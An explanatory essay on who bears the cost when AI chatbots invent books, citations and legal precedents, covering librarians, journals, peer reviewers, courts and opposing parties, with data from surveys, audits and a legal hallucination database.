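# Who bears the cost when AI confabulations burden third parties

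## How an invented answer becomes someone else's work

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, sometimes present false statements as fact. They may describe a novel that no one wrote, a court decision that no judge gave, or a discount that a shop never offered. These statements are usually called hallucinations, but critics cited in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) object that a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. Calling them confabulations avoids this problem.

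An invented answer harms the person who asked the question and believed it, but much of the burden falls on people who never asked anything. A librarian looks for a novel that doesn't exist, a judge looks for a decision that no court made, and a shop assistant has to explain that there is no discount.

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and at least one edition of The Philadelphia Inquirer ran a syndicated summer reading list that a freelance writer had produced with AI and not checked. MPR News' *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* (2025) reported that the list recommended *Tidewater Dreams*, a book Isabel Allende never wrote. Ten of the fifteen books did not exist, according to Gizmodo's *Librarians Are Tired of Being Accused of Hiding Secret Books*. Readers then asked their libraries for them. Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, told the news site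 404 Media that he had been getting requests for nonexistent books since late 2022 and that the list made things worse, in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*.

### The path, and where it could have stopped

Four roles matter in a case like this. The developer builds the model. The deployer offers it to the public in its own service. The two are often the same company, but Carnegie Mellon University's library, for example, runs its own AI reference agent. The user asks the question and acts on the answer. The third party took no part in the exchange but is burdened by it. In the reading list case, the freelancer was the user and Kristan was a third party. The newspaper readers who made a trip for nothing were also third parties, strictly speaking.

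The usual path has five steps.

1. The model produces a plausible item, such as a new title under a real author's name.
2. The user does not check it.
3. The user sends it on, as a request to a library, a filing in a court, a complaint to a business or a piece of published text.
4. Whoever receives it cannot tell at sight that it is false, and searches.
5. The search finds nothing, and the searcher has to explain why, or try to prove that the item does not exist.

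Almost all the labour comes after the request arrives, and almost all the chances to avoid it come before.

The developer can act first, by training the model to say when it does not know or by giving it a catalogue to search before it answers. The deployer can then tie answers to its own records and show the user the source of each answer, but this helps only as far as the records are reliable. In February 2026, Carnegie Mellon's agent wrongly told a user that the library offered an audiobook streaming service. It had drawn on a 2019 news article, according to CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026), and it repeated the answer when the user questioned it.

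The user can catch an invented title most easily. Looking up a novel in WorldCat, the global library catalogue, takes about a minute. The user also knows that the title came from a chatbot, which nobody further along can easily find out. People who don't know this have to do much more work. The Library of Virginia's *The Case of the Phantom Article* (2023) describes how two librarians searched databases, endnotes and old print indexes before one of them reread the web post that had cited the article and recognised the style of ChatGPT. A sentence disclosing the use of ChatGPT would have saved them most of that search.

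The third party is the last to deal with an invented answer and can only limit the damage. A library, for example, can cap the time it spends on a request or post a standing answer. UMKC Libraries' *I can't find the citations that ChatGPT gave me* answers users who arrive with references they can't find.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the experiments on how people use AI advice and separated three things that researchers often conflate: whether people doubt an answer, whether they verify it, and whether they rely on it. Someone can doubt an answer and use it anyway. General warnings do little. In one experiment, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students responded to its diagnostic advice. Cited sources work better because they make checking easier. Explanations can increase people's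 reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail looks promising, though the evidence is thin. Most of these studies recorded only whether people relied on the answer, so we can largely only guess how much they checked.

People can also be expected to check less when the harm would fall on a stranger. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models an expert who consults an AI system before choosing between a safe action and a risky one that pays the expert more but may harm someone else. The expert can verify the AI output at a cost *k*, and suffers a loss *d*, mostly to reputation, if harm follows. If *d* is zero and there is no legal liability, the expert always does best with the risky action, so checking is not worth any positive *k*. A reader who asks a library for an invented novel is close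 to that position, because the reader risks a little embarrassment at most and does not take the librarian's lost half hour into account.

### Cheap to produce, dear to disprove

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists translation and summarising systems that produced fluent text without enough grounding in evidence before chatbots did. The fullest account of the cause is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at Georgia Tech and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A model first learns from a huge body of text which strings of words are likely. It learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns, but birthdays and dissertation titles do not. If the training text contains such a fact once or never, the model learns what an answer looks like but not the answer itself. In May 2025 the researchers asked three popular chatbots, none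 of them searching the web, for the title of Kalai's own dissertation. All three gave a credible title in computer science, but none had the right title or the right year.

They also derive a lower limit on the error rate of a model after this first stage of training. For facts with no pattern behind them, it is, with at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

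where *s* is the share of the training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. For birthdays *E* is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. With a billion examples the third is about the same. If a fifth of the birthday examples are one-off facts, then, a well-calibrated model will get at least 19 per cent or so of birthdays wrong. For book titles the number of wrong answers has practically no limit and the second term vanishes.

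Confabulation is not inevitable in a finished product. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a system that answered a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never confabulate. Later training can push a model towards abstention, although the usual tests reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a third party that keeps a large archive, overstated the problem when it warned researchers in its *Important notice* that generative AI tools always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. The tools can indicate this, but they often don't.

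An AI model can invent a title in a fraction of a second, but finding out whether an item exists or a statement is true takes someone more time and money. A librarian can confirm that a book exists from one catalogue record, but has to look everywhere it might be to show that it doesn't. If there are ten such places and a real item is equally likely to be in any of them, a librarian who checks them one at a time will find it after five or six on average, but will search all ten for an invented one. The gap is wider in practice because librarians try the most likely place first.

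Even then the answer is not final. Emilia Marcyk, a reference librarian at Michigan State University, said in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* that she cannot prove an article does not exist. She can only tell the person where she would expect to find it and that it isn't there. How hard it is to show that something doesn't exist depends on the kind of item. A novel from a commercial publisher ought to be in WorldCat, so its absence there means a lot. Absence means less for a zine or a broadcast, which, as Kristan noted, may never have had a record. For an unpublished letter there may be no general register, and Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia said in Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that it is "much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist".

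False references existed before chatbots. Gizmodo recalls that in 2017 a professor found an imaginary article, in effect filler text, in the references of at least 400 papers. That was a single article, so one person could expose it for everyone. But a chatbot can invent a different reference for each user, so one librarian's work is of little use to the next. The summer reading list was an exception because thousands of people saw the same titles, and a single page such as Canton Public Library's *What to Do with Fake Book Recommendations?* could deal with all of them.

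Marcyk said that before ChatGPT, she could be fairly certain that a citation someone sent her existed somewhere, however hard it was to get. If a search failed, the cause was a typing error or a bad memory, and it was worth continuing to look. Now the source may not exist. If librarians respond by giving up sooner, which would be reasonable, some people who request real but obscure sources won't get them, and they are third parties too.

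### Whose cost counts as external

Economists call a cost external when it falls on people who neither chose the activity nor are paid for it. Suppose a reader saves ten minutes by asking a chatbot for a book instead of browsing a catalogue, and a librarian then spends thirty minutes searching for the invented title. Together they lose twenty minutes. Yet the reader has gained, the developer may have earned a fee, and neither has any reason to act differently next time. Internalising the cost means making whoever causes it bear it, so that they take it into account. If the library charged the reader for the thirty minutes, the reader would check first. If it could charge the developer, the developer would have a reason to make the model decline to answer more often.

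*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a pricing model for firms that sell automated work, with a fee for each use plus a liability premium that rises with the difficulty of verifying the task. Claims that a particular archival letter exists would be expensive under this model, while claims about well-known novels would be nearly free.

A user who loses out by relying on a chatbot's wrong answer is not a third party. In the best-known example, an Air Canada passenger acted on wrong information from the airline's chatbot and won a claim against the airline. That passenger was the airline's customer and had taken part in the exchange. Customers can also stop using a service. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models a market in which users who encounter a hallucination see the bad outcome and leave, so sellers who want to keep them have a reason to pay for verification. A librarian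 who has to deal with someone else's hallucination can't put that pressure on the seller, because the librarian has no subscription to cancel. Market pressure to reduce confabulation comes from paying users, so it is weakest when the burden falls on people who don't pay for the service.

A single invented answer can waste both the user's time and someone else's. Gizmodo quotes a woman who went to a bookshop for a book on metaphor that ChatGPT had mentioned and learned there that it did not exist. The wasted trip was her own loss as a user, but any time the bookseller spent looking was an external cost. When a library's own agent misleads a user who then asks the library's staff about it, the extra work falls on the library, which deployed the agent and can fix it or switch it off.

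De Chiara and colleagues use a broader definition of third parties that includes the patients and clients of an expert who relied on AI. These people did not consult the AI system either, but they chose the expert and can usually invoke a contract or a professional duty. The opposing side in a lawsuit has no such tie to the lawyer who cited an invented precedent.

### What the third party has to do, or loses

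The most obvious burden is the work of checking a claim, which falls on the librarian given a citation and on the judge or opposing lawyer given a list of precedents. Once invented items are common enough, a careful recipient has to check the real ones too, and so spends time checking even when every item turns out to exist.

Answering a mistaken demand can take persuasion, because the person making it may already be sure they are right. The ICRC found it necessary to tell researchers that a missing reference does not mean it is withholding information. Librarians told the Library Freedom Project, whose director spoke to 404 Media, that patrons become defensive about what a chatbot has recommended. A business has the same problem when a customer insists on a feature that its product never had. A better catalogue does not help much, because the recipient already knows the truth and spends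 the time persuading someone else.

A third party can lose customers or reputation to an invented answer without anyone contacting them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) records that ChatGPT output falsely accused a professor of sexual misconduct and a mayor of bribery. Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, complained on Techdirt in June 2026 that one website had quoted five EFF experts in two months, none of whom existed. Richman came across the articles, but a shop that loses a customer to a false statement in a private chat will probably never hear of it, so it can't correct the statement or bill anyone for the loss.

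## Libraries, archives and journals: searching for works that do not exist

Unlike that shop, a library does find out about invented items, because people ask for them. Eddie Kristan, the reference librarian who dealt with requests from the summer reading list, first searches for the title in his library's catalogue and then in WorldCat. If it is in neither, he begins to suspect AI. He may then check self-publishing platforms such as Kindle Direct Publishing, because a book that a chatbot wrote can still be on sale. In other cases the patron tells him that the title came from a chatbot, and he has to explain that the chatbot probably made it up.

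Asking at the start where the title came from would be less work, but staff often can't, because when a request arrives by email or web form there is nobody to question. The person making the request may not know where the title came from either, as in the Library of Virginia's phantom article case. AskAway's *How to Handle AI Generated References*, which advises the staff of a chat reference service in British Columbia, recommends a quick check with an ordinary search engine before searching library systems. Ojala (2026) reports in *Librarians, We Have a Hallucination Problem* that medical librarians have suggested searching Google Scholar for the exact title, but warns that invented references turn up there too.

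A journal article is in one way easier to rule out than a book, because the citation gives its expected location. Jessica Waite, a librarian at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England, looked for two references that a colleague couldn't find. She told Retraction Watch, a news site that covers research errors and misconduct, that she opened the cited journal issues and found completely different articles there.

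That disproves the citation, but the article might still exist elsewhere under a slightly different description. Librarians are used to rescuing garbled references. The blogger who wrote about the phantom article on The UncommonWealth, the Library of Virginia's blog, once worked out that a patron asking for "Chicago in Black and White" wanted Erik Larson's *The Devil in the White City*. The phantom article was missing from the print and digital versions of its journal, but the journal, issue and date were real and the named author was a noted legal historian, so a small mistake in the citation seemed more likely than an invention. Ojala points out that such mistakes are old. People mistook the title of an 1887 Czech paper for its author's name until 1938.

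Unpublished records are harder still, because archives commonly describe their holdings by the box or series and not by the sheet. A real letter may not appear in the catalogue, so to be sure whether it exists, an archivist has to work out which boxes could hold it and search them. The ICRC warns in a notice that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. A made-up platform is relatively easy to dismiss. But when a reference to the ICRC's own archive leads nowhere, the citation may be incomplete, the document may be in another institution, or a chatbot may have invented it. The ICRC advises that telling these apart may require looking into the reference's administrative history.

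### How many requests there are

The best-known figure comes from the Library of Virginia. Sarah Falls, its chief of researcher engagement, told Vergano in December 2025 that the library estimates that ChatGPT generates 15 per cent of emailed reference questions. Some of these questions include invented citations, both to published works and to unique documents.

The 15 per cent is the share of emailed questions that come from ChatGPT, and only some of those ask for something that doesn't exist. If a third of them did (a guess purely for illustration), that would be 5 in every 100 emailed questions. An email that ChatGPT wrote about a real document may not create extra work for the library. But the estimate could also understate the problem, since people can copy an invented reference into an email they write themselves. Vergano's article doesn't give the number of emails or explain how the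 staff recognised ChatGPT's writing.

Retellings have changed what the figure measures. Popular Science's *Librarians can't keep up with bad AI* dropped the word "emailed" and applied the estimate to all the reference questions Falls's staff receive. Elsewhere it became up to 15 per cent of librarians' working hours, which Falls did not mention.

The Library Freedom Project, which trains library workers on technology and its ethics, has gathered testimony from many more libraries, receiving 555 responses from people in all types of library over three weeks in September and October 2025. In the preliminary results, presented in *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy* (Wilson, 2026), 85.9 per cent of respondents chose inaccuracy and hallucinations from a list of possible concerns about AI, and 90.8 per cent chose misinformation and fakes. The survey also asked how AI was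 affecting respondents' daily work, their field and their patrons. The answers included patrons asking about "AI citations or books", but Wilson does not say how many respondents mentioned this.

The organisers didn't seek a neutral sample. In the recruitment notice, which Guild (2025), in *LFP*, reposted to a group of academic librarians, they wrote that the survey reflected the project's sceptical approach and focused mostly on potential harms. They added that anyone who wanted a survey about how great AI is could find one elsewhere. Librarians with no complaint had little reason to reply. The responses are decent evidence that requests for invented works reach many libraries, but we can't use them to estimate how often.

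Other research is smaller or unfinished. Jinio and Lastimosa, in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, concluded that AI is shifting library labour towards verification and correction, but their data were 19 comments from Reddit threads they started themselves in April 2026. A survey about requests for articles that don't exist, announced through the State University of New York at Brockport, looks closer to what is needed. Edwards (2025), in *Call for Participation*, passed on its invitation to academic library staff who process interlibrary loan requests or help patrons find articles. The results do not appear to be out yet. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured what share of a library's requests are for nonexistent articles or how long the searches take.

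We have to rely on accounts from the people doing the work. The University of Essex library tells its users that loan requests for invented items can waste significant staff time, "as we have to search for them". Ojala expected the requests to fall as the problem became better known, but reports that they haven't. Both accounts of what happens are credible, but neither gives figures.

Some libraries are trying to hand the checking back to the person who used the chatbot. Essex asks users to verify that every item on an AI-generated list exists before requesting a loan. Falls said that the Library of Virginia would ask researchers to vet their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and would probably tell them that it must limit the time it spends on verification. This gives the work to the person who can do it most easily, but users who ignore the request lose nothing except perhaps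 the librarian's help.

### Patrons who trust the chatbot

Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University told WKAR that some patrons now arrive with an answer in mind and want the library to verify it. She also said that invented references have become harder to spot as chatbots produce more plausible ones. The librarian then has to disappoint someone who has seemingly good reason to think the item is real.

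Alison Macrina, who directs the Library Freedom Project, said that early survey results suggested patrons were growing more trusting of their preferred AI tool. Librarians reported that patrons treated them like robots in the library's own chat service, and Wilson's list of answers includes patrons who ignore that service because they think it is AI. If these reports reflect a wider pattern, chatbots are reducing libraries' authority somewhat as well as taking up their time, even among people who have never asked for an invented book.

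The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for wasted searches. It comes from librarians' impressions of their patrons, mostly through a survey that invited complaints, and nobody seems to have asked the patrons. Retellings have also added to the claim. Gizmodo attributed to Falls the suggestion that people don't believe librarians who tell them a record doesn't exist, but Vergano's article, Gizmodo's source, contains no such remark from her.

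### Whether AI saves the staff time as well

A fair account of the time staff lose to these searches would subtract whatever time AI saves them. *Pulse of the Library 2025*, a global survey by the library software vendor Clarivate, credited generative AI with freeing up time for "more strategic and creative tasks". No measurements from a reference desk support that claim. The 2026 edition reported few gains in putting AI to use and no improvement in libraries' confidence. Some respondents to the Library Freedom Project complained of time wasted looking for efficiencies.

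Librarians may save more time on questions they never receive, because someone who gets a correct answer from a chatbot doesn't write to the library. Respondents told the Library Freedom Project that patrons had become less likely to ask for help. They reported this as a harm, but it could also mean fewer questions to answer. Nobody has compared this saving with the time spent on extra searches, so it's unclear whether reference staff as a whole have gained or lost time.

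AI can also help with searching. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, Claude found 21 real and relevant articles that no other tool retrieved, while PubMed, the standard medical database, found 31. But every chat tool except OpenEvidence, which specialises in medicine, also invented references. The rate varies a lot between models. *Trust, truth and transparency* tested nine on surgical information, and five invented no references, while 34 per cent of Grok 3's references were invented.

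Tools built for academic searching do better still. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, checked 100 references from two of them, Consensus and Undermind, and found that none was invented. Such tools first retrieve papers from an index and have the model write an answer that cites them by label. Program code can then check that each label matches a retrieved paper and reject the draft if one doesn't. This prevents invented references as long as the index contains only real works, although the model can still misreport what a paper found. Tay's test was small and informal, but it agrees with the few earlier studies. Librarians who choose such a tool can save time without making work for anyone else, but they don't control which tools their patrons use.

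### Invented references in published research

When neither the author nor anyone else checks a made-up reference, it gets into print and misleads readers. Waite's colleague had taken the two missing references from a paper in a Springer Nature journal. When she searched for the paper's other references, she found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest count of invented references, based on 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints that may not have passed peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers searched for each title in two large indexes, used a language model to remove non-academic references and repair badly extracted titles, and looked up the rest in Google Scholar.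 Some titles always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes. The share that failed was stable until late 2022, so the researchers took it as a baseline and treated the later excess as invented.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39 per cent of references on arXiv, 0.21 per cent on bioRxiv, 1.91 per cent on SSRN and 0.27 per cent in PubMed Central. The projected total for the year was 146,932 invented references. The method estimates this total without identifying which references are invented. It probably misses some of the most widely copied ones, because it counts a title as real if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, which can also happen when authors copy an invented reference from one another.

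In a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues reported a much lower number for biomedicine, using a different method. They checked 97.1 million references in open-access PubMed Central papers published from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. The share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

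The two studies agree on the direction but differ widely on the level. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz's group found in more than three years. Topaz's audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and an article that doesn't exist would normally have none. This probably explains much of the gap. The group also estimated that 91 per cent of its flagged references were really invented but did not estimate how many it missed, so its *Lancet* figure looks more like a minimum than a best estimate. Zhao's estimate could be too high, since anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would count as invention.

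Computer science conferences have the same problem, according to two counts that Tay summarises. *GhostCite* (2026) covered 56,381 papers at leading AI and security conferences from 2020 to 2025 and found invalid or invented citations in 1.07 per cent of them, with a jump of 80.9 per cent in 2025. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, almost all of them from 2025.

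### Who does the checking

Most affected papers contain only a few invented references among many real ones. In Topaz's audit, 91 per cent had one or two. Checking by hand is therefore very inefficient. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each. If 0.27 per cent of references are invented, a reviewer would have to check about 370 on average, or the full lists of about seven papers, to find one. Peer reviewers are usually unpaid, so it isn't surprising that few of them do this.

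Existing filters let most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't set out to audit reference lists. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, and 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained in the published versions. Each one can mislead the next person who checks, because Google Scholar creates entries for works that it knows only from other papers' reference lists. A growing number of these entries match no real publication.

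Software can check references first, but someone has to investigate the false alarms. In Tay's test, the checking tool marked 7 of the 100 references as especially suspicious, and all 7 were real works with faulty details. If a journal had the same rate of false alarms and 0.27 per cent of its references were invented, an editor would look into about 70 real references for every 3 invented ones. Better software would reduce the false alarms, and a journal that required a working identifier for every reference could reduce the number of doubtful cases.

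Outsiders often find the problem. After Waite complained, the author said she had submitted the wrong draft. She sent Retraction Watch a corrected list of 21 references, but the site could verify only four. A third list appeared to be real. The journal has since retracted the paper, according to Tay. By then a clinician, a librarian and a news site had all spent time on a reference list that the author could have checked before submitting it.

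Scholars may also be credited with work they never wrote. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* describes an editorial by the editors of a higher education journal in which at least nine of 31 references were wrong or nonexistent, and some of these credited real scholars with imaginary articles. Zhao and colleagues found that the names in invented references are less likely than usual to belong to a real researcher. When they do, the researcher has on average 68.8 per cent more publications than researchers named in comparable real references. A well-known professor may hardly notice an extra citation, and may even be flattered by it. Researchers whose real work would have been cited instead lose out, and they have no way of knowing.

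Reports from governments and consultancies don't go through a journal's editors and reviewers before publication, so checking them is left to anyone who takes an interest. In May 2025, reporters at the news site NOTUS checked every citation in the first report of the US government's Make America Healthy Again commission and found that at least seven of the cited works didn't exist, according to Gizmodo. Later that year, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report that contained invented references. The refund went to the department that commissioned the report, although the references were spotted by a third party, the University of Sydney academic Chris Rudge, who had checked the report for free.

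### What publishers and arXiv now require

When Topaz's audit ended in February 2026, publishers had not corrected, retracted or otherwise acted on over 98 per cent of the papers in it, though in many cases they may not have known of the problem. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts with doubtful references to their authors and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of such references. PLOS said it was exploring ways to screen references across all its journals. Topaz's group wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review, which would at least spare reviewers the work.

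Editors disagree about what to do with published papers that contain invented references. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue that all such papers should be retracted, partly because this would make authors more careful. Topaz would retract only those where the invented references are central to the conclusions and would correct the rest. David Resnik, who works on research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, takes a similar view. He and Mohammad Hosseini argue in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* that an invented citation can amount to misconduct when citations serve as a paper's data, as they do in a literature review. The stricter rule would be a stronger deterrent, since an author who risks only a correction has less reason to check references. But it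 would also remove sound results from the literature over a stray reference, which would harm the people who rely on those results.

arXiv has gone furthest. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model had produced, and invented references are one of its examples. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm and through complaints from readers. It typically holds all co-authors responsible, provided that they agreed to be listed. After the year is up, it may ask an author for work that has already passed peer review, and it typically lifts this condition after three such papers.

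The ban penalizes authors for not checking, which a librarian or a peer reviewer has no power to do. How much it deters them depends on the chance of getting caught. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, said the rise in submissions held for review was already putting "a major strain" on staff and volunteer moderators. Suitable detection tools exist, he said, but testing and deploying them takes a lot of work, and they soon go out of date as AI tools change and authors adapt.

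## Courts and opposing parties: invented precedents and who pays for finding them

arXiv can ban an author for submitting invented references, but it can't make the author pay the moderators who found them. A judge has roughly that power. Courts seem to be the only place so far where someone who has spent hours disproving an AI system's invention has an established way to get money for it, so they show how well cost shifting works when the rules already exist.

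Lawyers in the United States and England rely on precedents, which are earlier decisions that bind or guide a court. Chatbots invent precedents, just as they invent books and articles.

### What one invented precedent sets off

The first well-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline in the federal court in Manhattan. On 1 March 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief that relied on decisions ChatGPT had made up. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court they had looked for the decisions and couldn't find most of them. Judge P. Kevin Castel's court looked too, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, confirmed that it had no such case. Castel ordered the passenger's lawyers to produce the decisions, and they handed in more text from ChatGPT. In May he issued an order to show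 cause, which required them to explain why the court should not punish them. He held a hearing on 8 June and ruled on 22 June, about sixteen weeks after the brief. He wrote that the lawyers had "doubled down" and had not begun to tell the truth until 25 May, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

The opposing party is usually the first to search for an invented precedent. A company that pays its lawyers by the hour pays for that search, a lawyer on a fixed fee absorbs the cost, and taxpayers cover it when the opponent is a city or a government department. How long the search takes depends on what is wrong with the citation. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* distinguishes five kinds of false citation. A database lookup exposes a case that doesn't exist or a reference that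 leads to a different case. For a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a real decision that doesn't support the argument, someone has to read the decision. A wholly invented precedent is therefore among the easier fabrications to disprove, much easier than an invented unpublished letter supposedly held in an archive.

The public pays for the time judges and their staff spend on invented precedents. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes orders in which two federal judges described this work. Marina Garcia Marmolejo, who sits in Laredo, Texas, wrote that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for finding false citations, let alone for reading the growing case law on them. Lee Dunst in New York found that five cases cited in a motion didn't exist and had to research lawyers' misuse of AI when he should have been settling a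 routine point of procedure. Other people's cases have to wait, though nobody seems to have measured for how long.

The opposing party's legal bill grows when a lawyer defends invented citations. In a New York case, a lawyer answered a request for sanctions over invented citations with a brief that contained several new ones, according to Justice Joel Cohen's order. In *Deutsche Bank v. LeTennier*, a foreclosure appeal in the same state, the bank's lawyers found that the opening brief cited six cases that didn't exist. The homeowner's lawyer blamed formatting errors and cited more fake cases, and the bank's lawyers had to check each new batch. The appeal papers eventually contained 23 fake citations, according to NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*.

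In *Cassata v. Macrina Architects* (2026), another New York case, the plaintiff's lawyers told the court that the other side had copied almost all of an AI-written brief from an unrelated case, where a judge had already condemned it. They filed a reply and two letters about this, the second letter nine days after receiving the other side's brief.

Some of the work falls on people outside the lawsuit. Castel attached a copy of the invented *Varghese* decision to his ruling as a warning, and the two main US legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, loaded its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed the text within days and added disclaimers, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both now put a notice on any decision that discusses invented citations. By 5 June 2026 Lexis had 889 such decisions and Westlaw had 797. The precautions seem to work,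 since only one other court has cited *Varghese*, and only to describe the problem. Justice Linda Kevins of New York warned in January 2026 that invented opinions may also damage the reputation of the judges named as their authors, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches at HEC Paris and Sciences Po, has kept a public database of these decisions since April 2025. It listed 206 cases in July of that year (MPR News, 2025) and 712 by late December. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, of which 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. The US share is high partly because American court records are easier to get. The database's total had reached 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations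 in legal filings*). The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK list of suspected and confirmed cases, which reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Charlotin lists a decision if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. He leaves out allegations, with a few exceptions that he describes as judgement calls. Many of the decisions only warn the filer, so an entry does not necessarily mean that someone was punished.

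For an invented precedent to get into the database, someone has to notice it, a judge has to write about it, and Charlotin has to find the decision. There may be no decision to list if the filer withdraws the brief after the opponent points out the mistake, if the case settles, or if nobody checks the citation. UNC Law Library's blogger found it "somewhat chilling" that we see only the instances where someone got caught and the court reported it. The count is therefore best read as a minimum, even if a few entries turn out not to involve AI.

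The database's count is a minimum, and it is small compared with the number of lawsuits. The database had about 720 US federal cases by the start of June 2026, while people file roughly 150,000 federal civil cases a year, not counting those brought by prisoners. Charlotin suspected in 2025 that there were many more cases than he had found, but in November 2026 he told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered".

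They also appear to be getting rarer. He logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. The latest figures will probably rise as he finds more decisions, so the drop may be smaller than it looks. It may also save opponents less work than expected. Legal research tools that search real decisions before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent in a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, which UNC Law Library cites. If these tools misdescribe real cases instead of inventing them, a quick lookup will no longer catch the error.

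### People who represent themselves

Pro se litigants, people without a lawyer, account for 885 of the 1,492 US entries in Vaquill's count, or 59 per cent. They often can't afford the commercial databases that lawyers use to check citations, and some don't know that a chatbot can invent a case, as *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the Free Law Project, a nonprofit, for checking citations against court records. But people will use these tools only if they already suspect a citation.

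Two studies from 2026 estimated how much AI-written text reaches the US federal courts. They covered different groups of filings, and neither counted invented precedents.

For *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) randomly sampled 200 complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022. The share flagged then rose from 1 per cent in 2023 to 3.5 per cent in 2024, 10.5 per cent in 2025 and 18 per cent in early 2026. These figures cover complaints by lawyers as well as by pro se litigants, who represent themselves. The rate for pro se litigants alone may well be higher than 18 per cent, because the archive that supplied the documents has relatively few of their complaints. With only 200 documents for 2026, the true share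 in that archive could plausibly be from 13 to 24 per cent.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, studied 12,842 complaints, all pro se, in civil rights cases and a mixed category of cases under other statutes. He scored each for three signs of AI writing: even sentence lengths, words typical of AI and varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so he subtracted the share of older complaints that scored equally high. This left 13.9 per cent of freely written complaints and 4.3 per cent of those on standard court forms. For the freely written complaints, a looser threshold gave 15.4 per cent and a stricter one 10.3 per cent.

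These estimates depend heavily on the detector. In November 2026, researchers at Stanford found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. But Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged from 10 to 98 per cent of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The rise in AI writing is clear in all three studies, but its exact level is uncertain.

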